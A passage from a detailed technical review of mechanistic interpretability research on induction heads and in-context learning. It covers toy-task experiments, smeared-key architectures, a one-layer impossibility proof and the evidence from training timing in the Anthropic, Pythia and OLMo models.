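On this task, the model also had an earlier way of using context, which became unnecessary once the induction heads formed. Singh and colleagues deleted what the first-layer heads send straight to the output, while keeping the second layer's attention patterns and values unchanged. This lowered the finished model's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The same deletion lowered accuracy noticeably in earlier snapshots, perhaps because the first layer was using skip-trigrams. On natural text, too, a head that matters early in training could be irrelevant by the end, and measuring at only one point would miss this.

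Their results also suggest caution in interpreting experiments that delete one head at a time. Several second-layer heads became induction heads. Deleting the strongest lowered accuracy by only about 1%, and deleting any other had almost no effect. Yet the network could reach about 98% accuracy with either the strongest head alone or all the others together. A researcher who relied on single deletions would have concluded that most of these heads did nothing. Such redundancy makes the deletions in small language models more likely to understate the role of induction heads than to exaggerate it.

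### Training only the induction circuit

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues simplified the problem further in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025). Their input is N pairs of items and labels, all random vectors, followed by one of the items as a query. The model has two layers with one attention head each and a final linear layer. It keeps each layer's output separate from that layer's input, so different kinds of information can't interfere.

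If each vector has D numbers, the model has 28D² weights, or 114,688 when D is 64. The researchers prove that only 19 quantities change during training, whatever D is. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that every update uses the whole distribution of possible inputs, and that this distribution is the same in every direction. The last assumption makes the reduction possible. If rotating all the items leaves the distribution unchanged, the average update can't be larger in one direction than in another, so each block of weights can only grow as a whole.

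Three of the 19 quantities are large at the end of training, and together they form an induction head. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the query attend to the label whose item matches, and one sends that label to the output.

The researchers then trained the model again with the other 16 quantities held at zero. The three remaining quantities developed almost as before, but slightly faster. Nine of the 16 would have let the second layer use the first layer's output in other ways. The induction head formed without them, so in this setting it doesn't depend on a broader ability to compose. But the other forms of composition have no use in this task, so the result can't show that they are equally unimportant in a model trained on natural text.

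With only three quantities left, the researchers can work out the order in which these grow. They count a quantity as having emerged when it passes ½, and they prove that copying emerges first, then the match, then attention to the previous token.

1. Before any attention has formed, each layer simply averages over the context. The average contains the right label in a share of about 1/N, so the output layer can already reduce the loss a little by passing it on. Copying emerges in a time proportional to N.
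2. The untrained first layer also averages over everything up to its own position. The label in sixth place gives its item, in fifth place, a weight of 1/6, and the next label gives that same item only 1/8. Each item therefore leaves its strongest trace at its own label, and the second layer can begin to match on it. The signal is very weak, so this takes a time proportional to N².
3. Once copying and matching work, sharper attention to the previous position pays off strongly, and it emerges quickly.

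For long contexts, doubling the number of pairs makes the whole process take about four times as long. The proof of the order and of these times also assumes that all the vectors are at right angles to one another and that the query always repeats the last item.

This order is reversed in the two-layer language model, where the previous-token heads begin to sharpen before the induction heads form. A likely reason is that attending to the previous token is useful by itself in natural text. It helps the model predict "ux" after "L" and "in", and Hoogland and colleagues suggest that previous-token heads may contribute to learning such phrases. With random pairs, it doesn't help until the rest of the circuit exists. If this is right, a language model can learn one part of the circuit before the others exist, and its plateau should be shorter than in a task where all three parts start from nothing.

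### What the controlled tasks leave out

These experiments explain how an induction head forms when the task requires one, but their tasks differ from natural text in ways that matter for the claim about in-context learning. In both tasks, the query always has exactly one match in the context, and the answer is always the label attached to that match. In ordinary text, the current word may be new, or it may have occurred five times with five different continuations. A model can also predict the next word in many other ways, such as from grammar or the document's topic, and several of these improve with context too.

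Tasks with useful partial solutions produce more than one plateau. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), attention-only models learn sequences in which the next token depends on the two before it, by rules that the model must infer from the sequence itself. The model first predicts from how often each token occurs, then from the frequencies of pairs, and then of triples. Between these strategies, the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. Models with a single attention head never got beyond pairs. The authors expect simple but incomplete solutions to be common in language modelling too, and they leave open whether such solutions speed up or slow down the formation of the circuits that replace them.

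The controlled tasks also measure something different from the in-context learning score. A model that labels characters correctly 99.99% of the time has solved its task, and induction heads account for almost all of that success. The in-context learning score averages over every kind of token in thousands of documents, including many that no earlier repetition could help to predict, so the controlled tasks give no estimate of how much of the 0.4 nats depends on matching and copying. Their models also have two layers and no MLPs, which leaves little room for the other composed circuits that the fork requires.

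## Smeared keys: giving a one-layer model the means to form induction heads

Induction heads and in-context learning appear together in an ordinary training run, so timing alone can't show that one causes the other. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture to make induction heads easier to form and checked whether in-context learning changed too. The most useful case is a model with a single attention layer, which normally has neither.

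The altered architecture, called smeared keys, mixes each token's key with the preceding token's key. This gives a single layer information about the preceding token that it otherwise lacks.

### Mixing each key with the one before

Each head gets one extra trainable number, α. The sigmoid function turns α into a share s between 0 and 1, and s sets the mixture:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−α))

new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

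The first token has no predecessor, so its key stays the same. Queries and values don't change. The head is an ordinary one when s is 1, but when s is 0, every position after the first carries the key of the preceding token, which is the one-token shift that a two-layer model has to build itself. Each head learns its own s, so a layer can contain both shifted and unshifted heads.

Suppose the model is at the second A in the text A B C A, which follows a start marker. The keys are (4, 0, 0) for A, (0, 4, 0) for B, (0, 0, 4) for C and (0, 0, 0) for the start marker. The query at the second A is (1, 0, 0), so its dot product with any key is the key's first number.

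With ordinary keys, the five scores are 0, 4, 0, 0 and 4. The head splits its attention between the two As and almost ignores B. With s at 0, each key moves one place to the right and the scores become 0, 0, 4, 0 and 0. The softmax gives B a weight of e⁴ / (e⁴ + 4), or 54.6 / 58.6, which is 93%. The weights for two values in between show how far the shift has to go:

| Token | s = 1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.1 | s = 0 |
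|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| A | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| A (current) | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

At s = 0.5 the head gives B and the two As equal scores, and larger keys would not help, because all three scores would grow together. When s is below 0.5, B gets the highest score. An α of about −2.2 gives s = 0.1, which is enough to put 88% of the attention on B. The value at B still encodes B, so a head that copies what it attends to will raise the probability of B, as an induction head should.

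A model with smeared keys doesn't need to learn to do what a previous-token head does. When Singh and colleagues supplied the whole first-layer part of the circuit from the start of training, the drop in loss took less than half as long. Smeared keys should therefore make the phase change happen earlier, though not necessarily more gradually.

Smearing is also more limited than a real first layer. In a one-layer model the query contains only the current token, so a smeared head can match only on that token. Heads in deeper models often match on several preceding tokens, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves that two ordinary layers can represent induction heads that match on any fixed number of them. The one-layer smeared model thus tests the simplest kind of induction head in isolation.

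### The impossibility proof and how smearing escapes it

In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky prove that an ordinary one-layer transformer must grow in proportion to the length of the text to do induction. Their proof turns a transformer into a way of sending a message. Alice has a string of k bits, and Bob must name the bit at a position only he knows, after a single message from Alice. Because she doesn't know which bit he needs, her message must be at least k bits long. If it were shorter, two different strings would produce the same message, and Bob would name the wrong bit for one of them at any position where they differ.

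1. They write Alice's bits into every second position of a text. In front of each bit they put a 0, except for the bit that Bob wants, which gets a question mark. The text ends with another question mark. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the text reads 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?.
2. At the final question mark, induction gives the token that followed the earlier question mark. That is Bob's bit, here 0.
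3. A head's output at the final position is a weighted average over all positions. Both people know the query, since it comes from the question mark. Each key and value depends on a single token and its position, so Alice can work out what her positions contribute and Bob can work out the rest.
4. For each head, Alice sends the weighted average of her values and the logarithm of their total weight. Bob combines these with his own part and reads off the answer. With h heads, m numbers per vector and p bits per number, the message has C × h × m × p bits for some constant C.
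5. The message can't be shorter than k bits, so h × m × p must be at least k / C. The text has n = 2k + 1 tokens, which makes this (n − 1) / 2C.

Two ordinary layers can manage with a fixed number of heads and a fixed width, provided that p grows with the logarithm of n.

The third step fails with smeared keys. The key at one of Alice's positions now includes part of the previous token, which only Bob knows, so neither of them can calculate that position's contribution alone. The proof requires each key to depend on only one token, a restriction that Olsson and colleagues removed. Xu, Cheng and colleagues later proved that in a closely related design, one layer with a single head can represent induction exactly.

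But the theorem doesn't explain why Anthropic's ordinary one-layer models failed. With 12 heads, 768 numbers per vector and 16 bits per number, h × m × p is 147,456. Even if C were only 1, the bound would rule out such a model only for texts of more than about 295,000 tokens, and these models read at most 8,192. The bound is this weak because the theorem lets the output step be any function, so a wide one-layer model could carry the whole text to the last position and do the search there. An attention-only language model has no such step. It fails for the simpler reason that no head can tell what came before B, and the training runs also show that it fails.

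### Two predictions

Before giving their results, Olsson and colleagues set out what each hypothesis implies. If induction heads are the primary mechanism of in-context learning, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might go through it earlier than usual. If induction heads are one of several major factors, some of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time.

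The gain can have an early and a late part only in models with at least two layers, because an ordinary one-layer model has no phase change and so no usual time for the gain to arrive. In a deeper model, looking for these two parts tests the composition objection quite well, because smearing makes induction easier to learn but leaves most other composed circuits as hard to learn as before. If those circuits produce much of the gain, their share should still arrive at the same time as in an ordinary model.

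The test has two weaknesses. Any other circuit that needs to know the preceding token would also form earlier, so a single early jump wouldn't rule it out. The second weakness is that a two-layer model has few mechanisms that could form late. They would be more likely in a six-layer model, where many more pairs of heads can compose.

### Results for one and two layers

Olsson and colleagues trained each smeared model in the same way as the small models and compared it with an ordinary control.

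| Layers | Ordinary keys | Smeared keys |
|---|---|---|
| One | No phase change | Phase change |
| Two | Phase change | Phase change, earlier than in the control |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports that the induction heads and the gain in in-context learning moved together. It mentions no second, later jump in the two-layer smeared model. The results therefore fit the hypothesis that induction heads are the primary mechanism of in-context learning.

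The controls also address several of the confounders that weaken the evidence from timing. Smeared and ordinary models saw the same text in the same order and followed the same schedule, including the learning-rate warm-up. The phase change still moved in the two-layer pair, so neither the schedule nor a particular stretch of text can determine when it happens. Comparing the two one-layer models avoids the problem that one-layer models might differ from deeper ones in many ways, because these two have the same depth and differ by one number per head.

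Olsson and colleagues present the results as curves and don't state how large the one-layer model's gain is or how much earlier the two-layer model changes. If the one-layer smeared model reached about 0.4 nats, like the deeper models, the simplest kind of induction head would be enough for the whole improvement. If it stopped at 0.25 nats, the rest would have to come from something that needs a second layer.

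They also give neither the starting value of α nor the values the heads learned. A starting value of 0 would mean that half of every key came from the preceding token from the first step of training, which would give the model a considerable head start. The learned values would directly test the explanation, since an induction head in a one-layer model should end up with s well below one half. The prefix-matching score can show that a head attends to the right place, but the second measure that Olsson and colleagues use in small models, which is computed from the weights, exists only for models with more than one layer.

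### What the one-layer result says about composition

The smeared model has only one layer, so no head can use another head's output, yet it still goes through the phase change. This is the best evidence in the 2022 paper that the gain in in-context learning does not require a general ability to compose heads.

The smeared key does, however, contain the result of one particular composition. A two-layer model has to learn to carry information about the previous token forward, while the smeared model has this built in. The experiment shows that access to the preceding token is enough for a phase change, even without a broader ability to compose.

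The one-layer result doesn't show that other composed heads contribute nothing in models that have them, because a one-layer model can't contain them. Measuring their contribution would require allowing composition while preventing induction heads, whereas smeared keys allow a one-layer model to form induction heads without composition. A two-layer model with smeared keys can still build every circuit that an ordinary two-layer model can, because a head with s close to 1 acts as an ordinary head.

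### Other uses of the preceding token

Smearing was meant to make induction easier, but it also helps with any other lookup that depends on the token before the one attended to. Suppose a text contains "Mr Dursley" and has now reached its first "Mrs". A smeared head could learn to attend from "Mrs" to whatever followed "Mr", which an ordinary one-layer head can't do. It would predict "Dursley" correctly and raise the in-context learning score. But it would fail the test on random tokens, because it relies on a learned link between two particular words and not on a repetition.

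A head with s near one half can also respond to particular pairs of words. Its score for a position is the sum of a contribution from the token there and one from the token before, so it can attend more strongly to "York" in "New York" than to "York" or "New" elsewhere. Pairs of words often reveal more about a document's subject than single words do, so this could also lower the loss late in a text.

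Olsson and colleagues might count the "Mrs" example as fuzzy induction, in which the head matches a word with a similar one. That would be reasonable, but it would change what the experiment tests, because heads that fail the test on random tokens could produce part of the one-layer model's gain. Deleting only the heads that pass would show how large that part is, but they report no such deletions for the smeared models.

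Another useful control would have been to mix in the key from two positions back. This also adds one number per head and gives keys a similar amount of extra context, but a head that used it for induction would copy the word after the one it should predict. If this model didn't improve, extra context in the keys could not by itself explain the gain from smeared keys.

*KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that the effect is fairly specific. Its method mixes the key and value at each position with those of the previous position, using four trainable numbers per head. In the paper's analysis, induction corresponds to fully shifted keys and unshifted values, which is the smeared key with s at 0. Induction therefore doesn't need the shifted values that the method adds.

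They first trained models on random sequences drawn from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, in which each repeated token was followed by the same token as before. All the models used the design of Meta's Llama, including its MLPs. An ordinary one-layer model had difficulty learning the task. An ordinary two-layer model and a shifted one-layer model both learned it perfectly, but the shifted model learned much faster with half as many parameters. Giving the ordinary model four layers instead of two did not speed it up. Direct access to the previous token therefore helped on this task, whereas the extra room for composition in layers beyond the second did not.

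The shifted one-layer model also kept its advantage when the vectors were cut to only eight numbers, a width at which the ordinary two-layer model did very poorly. Xu and colleagues had expected this because the vector at B in an ordinary model has to hold A as well as B, which takes up room that a shifted key leaves free. In the constructions they compare, the two-layer model needs vectors twice as long as the shifted model's.

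Their second task was to memorise about 200 random pairs of tokens, each with a random third token that always follows. Shifting neither helped nor hurt at any of three model sizes, so it doesn't simply make training easier in general. But a model can store a fixed list of three-token phrases in its weights and predict them without searching earlier text. The task therefore doesn't test lookups like the one from "Mrs" to the word after "Mr", which may still account for part of the gain in Anthropic's one-layer model.

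### Minimal mechanism and main mechanism

Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for greatly increased in-context learning. This means that induction heads are a small addition that is enough to produce the increase in a model that lacks it. Calling them the main mechanism would be a different claim, that they produce most of the increase in a given model that has it.

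When mechanisms overlap, the gain from induction heads alone can differ from the loss caused by deleting them. Suppose a large model has induction heads and some other circuit, either of which alone would add 0.2 nats. If they help mostly with the same tokens, the two together might add only 0.25. Deleting the induction heads would then remove 0.05 nats, a fifth of the combined gain. A small model with only induction heads would still gain the full 0.2. It would do so whether or not large models rely mainly on induction heads, so we can't use its result to determine whether they do.

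*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* allows that other mechanisms may also contribute to in-context learning in larger models, and that the mechanism may change during training. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* gives a reason to take both possibilities seriously. It compares induction heads in 12 language models with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Few-shot performance depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Many of these heads started out as induction heads and changed later in training. Few-shot accuracy is a different measure from the in-context learning score, so these findings don't contradict the smeared-key result. They do show how a simple mechanism could come first and make a later one easier to learn, without remaining the main one.

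### Two depths and one run for each model

Olsson and colleagues write that with smeared keys the gain forms earlier in "two-layer and larger models", but they say in the model details that they present smeared models "only at one-layer and two-layer sizes". The second statement is more specific and fits the description of the results, which mentions no smeared model with more than two layers. No published result therefore supports the claim about larger models.

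The total of 34 models also supports this. The twelve small models and six full-scale ones make 18, and the books-only series would bring the count to 30 if it repeated all twelve small models. The remaining four would be enough for a smeared model and a control at each of two depths. The smeared-key series would then cover either attention-only models or models with MLPs, but not both, although the authors grade this argument "medium" for each group. If the controls were among the small models already counted, all four could be smeared models, and the series could cover both groups.

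They rate this evidence as weak for large models because, they say, the change makes a bigger difference in smaller ones. The smeared models have only one or two layers, so this trend consists of two points, and applying it to a 40-layer model is extrapolation.

Each model was also trained only once. This is not a serious problem for the one-layer result, because none of the paper's ordinary one-layer models goes through a phase change, so the smeared model is unlikely to have done so by chance. The two-layer result is weaker because it compares the timing of one phase change in each of two models, and the paper doesn't report how much that timing varies between runs of the same architecture. If it varies by as much as the observed difference, the comparison is not evidence that smeared keys made the phase change happen earlier. The paper's summary that the gain shifts "in a precisely matching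 way" is too strong for one new phase change and one earlier one.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of mechanistic interpretability, repeats the broad version of the claim, that smeared keys showed an architectural change can control when and whether a mechanism forms. The one-layer models are quite good evidence that such a change can control whether a mechanism forms, while the evidence about timing comes from the two-layer comparison.

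Neither of the outside comments printed with the 2022 paper covers smeared keys. The toy experiments by Xu and colleagues come closest to an independent replication. They confirm that one layer can learn induction once it has access to the previous token, and that it learns faster than two ordinary layers. But they measure accuracy only on induction itself, so they can't show how much of the in-context learning score on natural text depends on induction. Xu and colleagues also trained larger models with shifted keys and values, up to 19 billion parameters.

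A fuller version of the original experiment could use smaller models. Training smeared and ordinary models of one to six layers, each from several random initializations, would show how much the timing of the phase change varies by chance. The deeper models have enough pairs of heads to form other composed circuits, so they would also show whether part of the gain still arrives at the usual time.

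## Co-occurrence in larger models, up to 13 billion parameters and beyond

The argument for models with billions of parameters rests mostly on timing. Olsson and colleagues tracked the in-context learning score and the prefix-matching scores through the training of six "full-scale" models, which Anthropic also used for other projects. They did not delete heads from these models or train versions with smeared keys, so they could show co-occurrence but could not test causation directly.

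| Layers | Parameters, without embeddings | Numbers per vector | Heads per layer | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 million | 512 | 8 | 32 |
| 6 | 42 million | 768 | 12 | 72 |
| 10 | 200 million | 1,280 | 20 | 200 |
| 16 | 810 million | 2,048 | 32 | 512 |
| 24 | 2.7 billion | 3,072 | 48 | 1,152 |
| 40 | 13 billion | 5,120 | 40 | 1,600 |

All six models go through a phase change in which the score climbs steeply, between roughly the same two levels as in the small models, and some heads start to match prefixes. In the 24- and 40-layer models, most induction heads are in the first half of the layers, whereas in small attention-only models they are in the last layer. Many later layers in a large model can therefore process an induction head's output, so the head's effect on the prediction need not be a simple copy.

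The deletions were left out because of the compute they required. Deleting every head in turn at every snapshot would have meant running 22,400 altered versions of the 40-layer model over about 5 million tokens each, or about 115 billion tokens in total. A partial test, deleting only the 30 strongest induction heads one at a time in the final snapshot, would have taken far fewer tokens, about 150 million.

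The series also starts at four layers, so it has no counterpart to the small one-layer model, which never goes through the phase change. Its six-layer model has the same width and number of heads as the small six-layer model with MLPs, but it was trained on an improved version of the text, and some of its heads can attend only within a fixed distance. The two models are still similar enough to check whether the phase change appears at about the same time in the full-scale model's coarse snapshots as in the small model's dense ones. Olsson and colleagues don't make this comparison.

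### What fifteen snapshots can show

Olsson and colleagues analysed snapshots of the full-scale models at steps that double from 32 to 131,072, plus one or two from the end of training. Each model has 15 snapshots except the largest, which has 14. A step covers about a million tokens at first, so step 2,048 falls at 2.15 billion tokens. In the four smaller full-scale models, the next two snapshots fall at 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so a window from 2.5 to 5 billion contains one snapshot, compared with about 50 in the small-model series.

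In the two largest models, the number of tokens per step rises at some point after step 2,048. If it doubled immediately, step 4,096 would fall at 6.4 billion tokens and the window would contain no snapshot.

At this spacing, "the same window" means only that both curves are low at one snapshot and high one or two snapshots later. If prefix matching jumped at 2.3 billion tokens and the score at 4.2 billion, or the other way round, the plots would look the same as if both had jumped together. In the two-layer model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, induction heads formed and in-context learning improved during a stage that ran from 0.87 to 1.74 billion tokens, exactly one doubling. Snapshots at doubling intervals could have shown that entire stage as a single step between two points.

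Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that a match among 15 snapshots is weaker evidence, but argue that two sharp changes are very unlikely to coincide by chance in so many models. If two unrelated jumps were each equally likely to fall in any of the 14 gaps between snapshots, they would share a gap one time in 14. The chance of this happening in all six models would be about one in 7.5 million if the models were independent. But the six models read the same text in the same order. If each jump comes after a fixed number of tokens, a coincidence in one model would recur in all six, and the chance would still be one in 14.

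A shared cause, such as learning to compose heads, is a more important rival explanation than chance. It would make the curves match however many snapshots there were, so denser snapshots would help mainly by showing which change comes first.

### Why the score stays at 0.4 nats

After the phase change, the in-context learning score stays at about 0.4 nats for the rest of training in every model with two or more layers, up to the one with 13 billion parameters. One might expect larger models to have higher scores, since they are better at using context in many ways.

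Large models score about the same as small ones on in-context learning, measured as the loss at token 50 minus the loss at token 500, because they gain most of their advantage before token 50. As an invented example, suppose a small model's loss is 4.0 nats at token 10, 3.4 at token 50 and 3.0 at token 500, and a large model's is 3.1, 2.4 and 2.0. The large model is already ahead by 0.9 nats at token 10 and leads by 1.0 at tokens 50 and 500, so both models score 0.4. Olsson and colleagues found that most of the difference between their large and small models arises in the first ten tokens, after which the loss falls by roughly the same amount in each.

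The result also holds for positions other than 50 and 500. Olsson and colleagues measured the fall in loss from various positions to the last one, token 8,192, and it again varied only slightly between models. Around token 100, loss even falls slightly faster per token in the small models than in the large ones. The researchers interpret this as small models picking up easy information that large models already have.

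The score may be flat because the mechanism stays the same as models grow. How often a text repeats itself doesn't depend on the model, so once a model can copy repeated patterns, it may already get most of the benefit from them. A two-layer model would then gain about as much from repetition as a 40-layer one. If the fuzzy matching that Olsson and colleagues conjecture in large models helped much with ordinary text, those models should gain more than small ones after token 50, unless something offset the benefit.

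The other reading is that new mechanisms keep forming, but the difference stays constant because 0.4 nats is harder to gain from a lower loss. In the invented example, context reduces the small model's loss at token 50 by 12% and the large model's by 17%. But the two effects would have to balance across a thousandfold range of sizes and through most of training. Olsson and colleagues call this balance a mystery. They suggest that context may provide information that a model can't get in other ways, in which case that information would not get harder to extract as the model improved.

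The constant mechanism is the simpler explanation of the score. But even if induction heads produced the full 0.4 nats at every size, they would not explain why a large model predicts so much better than a small one after ten tokens. The score does not measure this early advantage. Part of it probably comes from knowing more about the world, as Olsson and colleagues note, but part may come from making better use of the first few tokens.

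Models of the same size can also have different scores. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The first was an ordinary 36-layer model with 3 billion parameters. They grew the second from four layers to 36 by repeatedly duplicating blocks of layers during training. The third had 28 distinct layers but applied a block of eight of them twice, for a total of 36 layers of computation.

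The grown and looped models both improved more than the ordinary model between early and late tokens. The looped model improved more because it started with a higher loss, and its loss was still higher than the ordinary model's at the end of the text. The gap was widest in the first eight tokens. A model can therefore score higher on this measure while predicting worse throughout the text. Similarly, Anthropic's large models predict better than smaller ones without scoring higher.

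### The argument from continuity

In small attention-only models, deleting heads shows that induction heads produce almost all of the in-context learning score. Olsson and colleagues extend this to large models by analogy. Large and small models go through the same phase change, have about the same score before and after it, trace similar paths in the plot of token losses and form induction heads, so the simplest guess is that the same mechanism is at work in both. If the mechanism changes with size, the researchers ask where it changes and why none of their measurements show it.

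These measurements would probably miss a change of mechanism. A high prefix-matching score shows that a model has induction heads but doesn't measure how much the model relies on them. The in-context learning score is an average over many kinds of token, so a new ability such as arithmetic could appear without visibly changing it. Deleting heads is the test most likely to reveal such a change, but there are no deletion results for the full-scale models.

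The alternative that the researchers find most compelling is that other composed heads produce more of the gain in large models than induction heads do. This fits the timing just as well, but the flat score across model sizes is some evidence against it. If large models acquired many useful circuits that small models have no room for, and these circuits added to the score, the jump should be bigger in large models. For the alternative to hold, the extra circuits would have to help mostly with tokens that induction heads already predict, or induction heads would have to contribute less as models grow. Either is possible, but each requires an assumption beyond large models having more room.

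### Timing in public models

Anthropic has not released its full-scale models. Most later work on timing uses Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, which published 154 snapshots of each model. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched each snapshot for the circuits, or parts of the model, that carry out particular tasks. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, then measured how strongly its heads behaved like induction heads.

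In most of the models, which ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and they didn't appear consistently earlier or later in the larger ones. This agrees well with the 2022 result, although a different group trained these models on different text. But Pythia's snapshots are also sparse at this point, at 1.1, 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits from snapshots where the model still performs poorly are generally not meaningful, which makes the start of the rise hard to date. They measured performance on specific tasks rather than the in-context learning score, so their results support the timing of the heads, but they didn't test whether the score jumps at the same time.

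Other specialised heads formed at about the same time as induction heads. If a text reads "John and Mary went out, and John gave a drink to", a name-mover head attends to "Mary" and copies it. This is not induction, because "to" has not occurred before. Name-mover heads formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens into training. They carry out the last step of a longer circuit, so they depend on earlier components. The alternative explanation is therefore right that other specialised heads form in this period, but how much they contribute to the in-context learning score is unknown.

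In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary model with a billion parameters as a control for another experiment and saved it every 100 steps, or about every 0.21 billion tokens. Its in-context learning score improved suddenly, as in Anthropic's models. They then recalculated the score using only passages where copying what followed an earlier match could not predict either token 50 or token 500, and this score did not improve suddenly.

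If name-mover heads and other composed circuits had produced much of the jump, part of it should have remained, since "Mary" after "to" is not a repeated continuation. The result therefore favours induction heads as the source of the jump, at least in this model. It isn't decisive, because induction heads tend to be wrong on the selected passages, as with "Potter" after "Mrs". Token 500 has more earlier matches that can cause such errors than token 50 does, and the errors could hide a gain from other circuits.

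The timing is less clear in newer models. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Yongzhong Xu (2026) compared Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B and OLMoE, two open models trained on different text. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, of which it uses only about 1 billion for each token. Xu dates the induction circuit in OLMo 1B to 23 billion tokens, more than four times the end of the 2022 window. In OLMoE, the circuit is already present in the earliest public snapshot, at 20 billion tokens, so the public snapshots don't show when it formed.

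The late date for OLMo may partly reflect a strict test. Xu counts a head as part of the circuit only if its attention to the right position is more than 50 times its average attention elsewhere. Even so, the late date is a reason not to treat 2.5 to 5 billion tokens as a universal range. Barez and colleagues repeat that range in their survey but attribute it only to the models of 2022.

| Series | Snapshots from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens |
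|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues, small models | About 50 |
| Olsson and colleagues, four smaller full-scale models | 1 |
| Olsson and colleagues, two largest models | 1 at most |
| Public Pythia snapshots, used by Tigges and colleagues | 1 |
| Xu, snapshots listed for the three models | 0 |
| Şahin and colleagues, ordinary model | About 12 |

Xu's comparison also shows that sparse snapshots can make separate events look simultaneous. During training, many heads become attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token whatever the text. In Pythia 1B, the first sinks appear in the snapshot at 6.3 billion tokens, and the previous listed snapshot is at 1.1 billion. Induction heads form in the same gap, if the dates from the other Pythia studies are right. In OLMo 1B the two changes are clearly separate, because sinks don't make up half of the heads until 264 billion tokens,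 more than ten times the token count at which the induction circuit forms.

Most of these results come from one training run per model, but there is some evidence that the timing is similar across runs for previous-token heads, which are half of the circuit. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that these heads appeared at roughly similar snapshots in every random seed of a very small Pythia model, with 14 million parameters.

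### Function-vector heads form later

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt tracked induction heads and function-vector heads in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's solved examples so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts. The more this raised the probability of the correct answer, the higher the head's function-vector score.

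Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, and their scores rose sharply before levelling off or declining slightly. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens, and strengthened gradually until the end of training at 300 billion. The researchers used only eight snapshots per model, but a sixteenfold difference is too large to be explained by the spacing between snapshots. So not all of the heads that matter for in-context learning form during the phase change.

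In the heads that changed from induction heads into function-vector heads, induction scores fell as function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head go the other way. They offer two explanations:

- Induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. The model learns the simple mechanism first, and some heads later replace it with a more effective one. This fits the order and the one-way change, but it doesn't explain function-vector heads that never had high induction scores.
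- Function-vector heads combine induction with something else. Their induction scores fall because they divide their attention among several jobs, not because they have stopped doing induction. But deleting function-vector heads that have low induction scores still badly damages few-shot performance, which is hard to explain if the combination is what matters.

Yin and Steinhardt lean towards the first explanation and propose testing it by removing induction heads during training.

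Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the same time as induction heads appeared, and long before function-vector heads appeared, which suggests that induction heads cause few-shot learning. In the finished models, however, deleting induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy little more than deleting random heads did, at least above a billion parameters. These results can both be true if induction heads produced the first improvement and other heads took over later. Barez and colleagues point out that deleting a head from a finished model shows only whether the model still depends on it, not whether that head first gave it the ability. Deleting induction heads at snapshots near step 1,000 could show whether they produced the first improvement, but Yin and Steinhardt don't report any such deletions.

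They did measure how deletions affect the in-context learning score in finished models, which partly fills the gap that Olsson and colleagues left. Their twelve models, including several versions of GPT-2 and one Llama 2 model, have up to 7 billion parameters. In the models with more than 345 million parameters, deleting induction heads affected the score more than deleting function-vector heads. This is evidence that induction heads still contribute to the score in models much larger than those in the 2022 deletion experiments. But the difference shrank as models grew, and comparing two kinds of head doesn't show what share of the score either produces.

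In the smallest models, deleting either kind of head affected the score no more than deleting random heads. This is surprising, because Olsson and colleagues had found induction heads essential in small attention-only models. The results don't directly contradict each other, because Yin and Steinhardt's models contain MLPs and the two groups deleted heads in different ways. But they make it harder to assume that induction heads play the same role in different kinds of models.

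These findings also complicate both readings of the flat score. Function-vector heads have a large effect on few-shot accuracy but little effect on the in-context learning score. A new mechanism can therefore form long after the phase change and leave the score nearly flat, even if nothing offsets its effect.

### Turnover among induction heads

The heads that perform induction can change during training, even in models that keep using induction. In each of the three models that Xu studied, only about a third of the heads that were in the circuit either when it formed or at the end of training were in it at both times. Some strong early induction heads faded, while others joined late. Deleting groups of heads showed that those that had become attention sinks no longer mattered. Heads that had switched to finding earlier copies of the current token still mattered, although they no longer passed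 the test for induction heads.

Induction heads may be more likely to lose their function in large models than in small ones. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that in a model with 14 million parameters, heads that started as induction heads kept that function throughout training. If so, the phase change is weaker evidence about how a large model works once trained, since many of the heads that formed during it may no longer be doing induction by the end.

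Kapl and colleagues found that most of the strong induction heads in their grown model descended from heads that already performed induction early in its growth, when the model was much shallower. Deleting the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores raised the loss on late tokens more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. How much a model relies on induction heads can therefore depend on how it acquired its depth, even when the number of layers and the training text are the same.

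### The largest models measured

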